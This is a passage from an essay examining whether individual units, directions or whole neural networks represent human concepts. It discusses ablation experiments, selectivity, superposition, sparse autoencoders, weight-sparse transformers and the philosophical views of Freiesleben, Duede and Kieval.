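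A unit can also seem unimportant because other units detect the same thing. If two units both detect beds, removing either may change little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this redundancy as a reason to distrust experiments that remove one unit at a time, although they too are sceptical about single units. The redundancy also weakens Freiesleben's inference from small effects. He supposes that even removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. He cites no experiment that did this, and experiments that removed whole sets of units suggest otherwise.

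Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most important units for a scene cost about 28 points on average, and removing ten cost more than 40, while removing random units did almost nothing. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did something similar with VGG-16, another image network, and asked it to tell one scene from all the others, so that guessing would give 50 per cent. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees:

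| Units removed from the last convolutional layer (512 in all) | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers chose the units using the training images and measured the damage on different ones, so the way they chose the units doesn't explain the result.

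But they chose the units for their importance to a scene, not for their match with a concept. So the experiment shows that the network relies mostly on a few units for each scene, but not what would happen to *airplane* without the airplane units.

Bau and colleagues came closer to that in a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

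This result counts against Freiesleben's guess about the airplanes, because losing half the trees is not minor and the loss was fairly specific to trees, though a generator may work differently from a classifier. But the result doesn't meet his requirement that removal destroy the concept's role, because nearly half of the trees remained. If it takes 20 units to remove half the trees, no single unit represents *tree*. Redundancy therefore supports a weaker view, that small groups of units represent concepts, which his definition allows.

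Evidence from language networks was less clear. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that a unit in a network trained only to predict text tracked sentiment, roughly whether a text is positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest removed this "sentiment neuron" in a 2019 study, which Freiesleben cites as evidence that removing a seemingly meaningful unit has little or no effect. Leavitt and Morcos describe the effect as equivocal. They also cite Dalvi and colleagues, who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

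### Training with and without selective units

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training. They measured how selective each unit was for one class:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then added the network's average selectivity to the loss:

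loss = prediction error − α × average SI

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them.

Penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent for a ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, another ResNet could become 2.5 times less selective without losing accuracy, and about 20 times less selective with a loss of around 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. To check whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from units to other directions, Leavitt and Morcos looked for highly selective directions and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

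Freiesleben concludes that networks don't need selective units to perform well, and the experiments support him. But they don't rule out that ordinary networks use the selective units they have. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit mattered in AlexNet, even if a differently trained network could perform well without one.

A unit can also be selective for a concept without being very selective for any one class. If a unit for a colour responded equally to half of 200 classes and ignored the rest, its class selectivity score would be only about 0.34. In the 2020 study of VGG-16, the units that matched concepts best were those that were important for many different scenes. A network could therefore lose some of its class selectivity and still have units for widely shared concepts. It would be less likely to keep a wheel unit that responded to only three of the 200 classes, because that unit would score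 about 0.98, almost as high as a detector for a single class.

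## Views that place concepts in directions or in the whole network

A direction can draw on many units, so it might stand for *wheel* even if no single unit does. Freiesleben's revised definition lets a direction count as a model part, so his two conditions apply to directions as well as units. His paper doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders, a widely used method for finding such directions. Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a network represent anything on their own.

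### Superposition

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. It can hold a third if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the network signals *wheel*, *grass* and *fur* by moving the activations one step along d₁, d₂ and d₃. To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction and adds up the products. A picture with only a wheel has activations (1, 0), which give a reading of 1 for *wheel* and interference of −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves the correct answer.

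When a wheel and grass appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each concept is only 0.5. When all three concepts appear, the activations cancel out to (0, 0). The arrangement therefore works best when the concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers call this superposition. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that it would make units polysemantic. In the example, the first unit's activation changes for all three concepts, although each concept has its own direction. If ordinary networks work this way, one should expect weak matches between units and concepts, even in a network that has learned the concepts well. But superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks, and the example only shows that it is possible.

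### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV needs a researcher to name a concept and supply examples. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x in two steps:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Each number in z gives the strength of one learned direction, or feature, and the function σ sets weak ones to zero. The rows of W_dec are the directions themselves, and x̂ is their weighted sum plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

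‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rewriting. The second adds λ for each active feature. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only around ten were active at a time.

In the two-unit layer, one feature along d₂ can describe a picture of grass, while features along the units' axes would take two, so the penalty favours d₂. But the loss rewards a short and accurate description of the activations. It has no term for human concepts or for what the network does next, so researchers have to test for both afterwards.

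### Do features respond to their concepts?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of the autoencoders' features. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases that used a related word in another sense.

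The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well each method made the model write about the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
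| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This simple direction detected concepts much better than the features did. The features' descriptions seem to explain much of the gap, because choosing features with labelled examples raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, without looking inside the network, did almost as well. So a high score on this test doesn't show that a direction tracks a concept rather than the words that usually come with it.

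Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This can show, for example, that a feature responds to little besides baseball, but not that it responds to most texts about baseball. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Many interpretable features often failed to respond, even though human judges confirmed that the texts were similar. On average, features in wider autoencoders also responded to a smaller share of the new texts. This is a serious problem under Freiesleben's definition, because coactivation requires a part to respond when the concept is present.

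### Steering and removal

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it answered an unrelated request. Another language model gave the answer three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

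The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, which supports Freiesleben's insistence on testing coactivation and functional role separately. Prompting steered best, but its success doesn't show where the model represents a concept. The difference in means is a more relevant comparison, and it beat the autoencoder features on both tests. *AxBench* is therefore stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against directions.

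Jørgensen and Hansen offer a partial rebuttal. They matched features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept at most the 50 best matches. With tags from several of the forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining which scored around 0.6 on the larger model in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better. Because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features and used different concepts and layers, their result shows that some features can control the output but doesn't establish that most can. Dropping a filter for steering ability changed the results only modestly, so features that matched a topic well tended to influence the output too.

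But steering is weak evidence about what a model normally does. Pushing a *baseball* feature far above its usual level might make the model write about baseball even if it ordinarily recognises baseball by other means. Removing the feature and measuring what the model can no longer do would test the feature's functional role more directly.

### Do the same features come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. If a network stores its concepts in particular directions, one might expect every run to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide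 up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Changing the autoencoder's size can matter less. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes on a chemistry model. Agreement varied between layers, but in an early layer, over 80 per cent of the smaller autoencoder's features matched a feature in one twice as large with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

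Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues make the 30 per cent figure look less damaging in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, and found that the stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them still reflected something reproducible. Two runs might produce the same plane with different axes, and the plane would then be a better candidate for a model part than any one direction.

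Recurrence doesn't prove that training created the features. A network with random weights also gives similar activations to texts that share many words, and an autoencoder could find regularities in those activations. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network and attribute to training only the features that the copy lacks.

### Networks designed to have meaningful units

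Directions may also have less of an advantage over units than superposition suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues used certain neurons in language models to trace which parts of a model cause particular behaviours. They report that these neurons provide as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

Freiesleben ends his paper by challenging researchers to show him a network whose units coactivate with human concepts and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. If they can, he writes, "I am sold". He mentions one way to build such a network, the concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. The model first predicts labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses those predictions to identify the bird. This design gives each concept an assigned place,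 but Freiesleben points out that it requires concept labels that most datasets lack.

A more recent candidate comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

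They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each task. They removed a part by freezing it at its average activation. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark.

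The models could still do the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits, but performed far worse when they froze only the circuits. This comes close to meeting Freiesleben's challenge, since *opening quotation mark* is a human concept. But they froze each circuit's parts together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of one unit. In addition, only some of the units kept the same meaning across all the training text, and in more complex tasks concepts were often still spread over several units.

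Another circuit detected whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to detect the outer list. This happened, and very long lists caused the same error in similarly capable ordinary models. Freiesleben wants falsifiable hypotheses like this one.

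Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even if the work on sparse models succeeded completely, Freiesleben promises only to accept that "this network" represents human concepts, so his doubts about ordinary networks would remain.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but also found evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full model does the tasks. A small circuit that gives the right answers may be using a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a similar problem with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In a toy network with a known mechanism, the method could represent a multi-step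 calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. The resulting description matched the network's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps, where one would look for a concept.

### Stricter tests of what a part does

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests single weights rather than units. Its method also tests what a part does when the concept is absent, which Freiesleben's definition fails to cover.

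They removed one weight at a time and had a language model propose up to 100 short descriptions of where in the text this changed the predictions. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

Here CE₀ is the model's normal prediction loss, ΔCE is the increase when the weight is missing everywhere, and CE_f is the loss after the partial restoration. They then restored the weight only where the description did not apply and used the same formula to calculate what they call the inverse.

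Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.01, a recovery of 0.90. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, an inverse of 0.10. The weight passes both thresholds, because recovery must be at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions as vague as "always".

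With 100 descriptions to choose from, some will fit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best one on ten new samples of text and required it to pass reliably:

| Network | Weights passing on the original text | Weights passing reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
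| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Without the new text, an eighth of Pythia's weights might have seemed interpretable. The low figures for ordinary models fit Freiesleben's doubts about individual parts, but they don't count against directions, which combine many weights. The figures may also be too low, because the descriptions could mention only nearby words and symbols, not meanings such as whether a phrase refers to a person. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight computes.

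### The whole network as the representation

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues ask how scientists can learn about the world from a model. A model is *elementwise representational* if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that neural networks generally aren't, and propose treating them as *holistically* representational, meaning that only the whole model represents something in the world.

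They imagine a researcher using real data from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to maths skills. Grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a linear model:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both parameters have a meaning. The model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55, and a grade 0.77 points higher for each extra point in Portuguese.

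She then trains a three-layer network on everything the dataset records about the students. The mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than the network. No weight in the network corresponds to the 0.77, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. She can still answer her question by averaging the network's predictions m(X) over students with the same Portuguese grade:

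E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]

Here Y is the maths grade, X_p is the Portuguese grade and X is everything known about a student. The equation holds exactly for the best possible predictor and approximately for a good network. The averages suggest that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only when the Portuguese grade is between about 8 and 17, but there are too few students outside that range to be confident.

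This is a sensible way to learn about students, but it can't show whether the network contains a concept such as *language skill*. Two networks with the same predictions would give the same averages even if they worked differently inside. The argument also moves too quickly from "not every element represents something" to "only the whole does". Directions and small groups of units lie between single elements and the whole network, and the paper itself allows that combinations of elements might correspond to concepts.

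In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "representation". An activation pattern represents something *functionally* if it helps the network do its task, and *relationally* if it corresponds to some aspect of the world. A pattern can represent something functionally without representing it relationally. Duede accepts that networks represent things functionally, and argues that in the relational sense they are highly idealised models. He compares them to a simulation of a fluid on a grid, which can reproduce the overall flow although most of its parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid.

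Duede considers the view that every weight helps to represent every content, so that "only the entire function" represents any of them. He doesn't adopt this view, but argues that if it were true, there would be even less reason to expect individual units to have meaning, because retraining could change what each unit contributes. The experiment on VGG-16's ski-resort units suggests that the view is too strong for at least some networks, because removing those units did little damage to the classification of other scenes.

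Duede would call a network a fine-grained representation if one could interpret a large proportion of its units and weights. Even the best sparse model falls well short of that, at 15 per cent of its non-zero weights. Friedman and Duede's later paper, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), concerns researchers who identify directions or circuits with beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede consider these methods too fragile on their own and want them combined with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts.

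According to Freiesleben, Phillip Kieval, a philosopher at the University of Florida, argues in another chapter of the same volume that networks learn representations that are useful for their tasks but not to people. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval adds that a scientific representation must let people draw justified conclusions about the world. Scientists usually achieve this by agreeing on what a model's parts stand for, which they don't do with a standard neural network. Probes and interventions can show that a network uses some information, but Kieval doesn't think this is enough to give scientists a representation they can reason with.

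These philosophers would therefore draw different conclusions from the quotation-mark units. If removing each unit destroyed the model's ability to match the marks, Freiesleben would have his example. Duede could accept that these few units are interpretable and still ask about the rest of the network. Kieval would say that the experiment explains the model but does not yet make it a scientific representation of Python code.

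Kieval would be more impressed by a network whose designers had built in knowledge of its subject. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design encourages the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two is no longer than a detour through a third. He thinks such constraints give scientists some reason to trust that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't say what any of its units represent.
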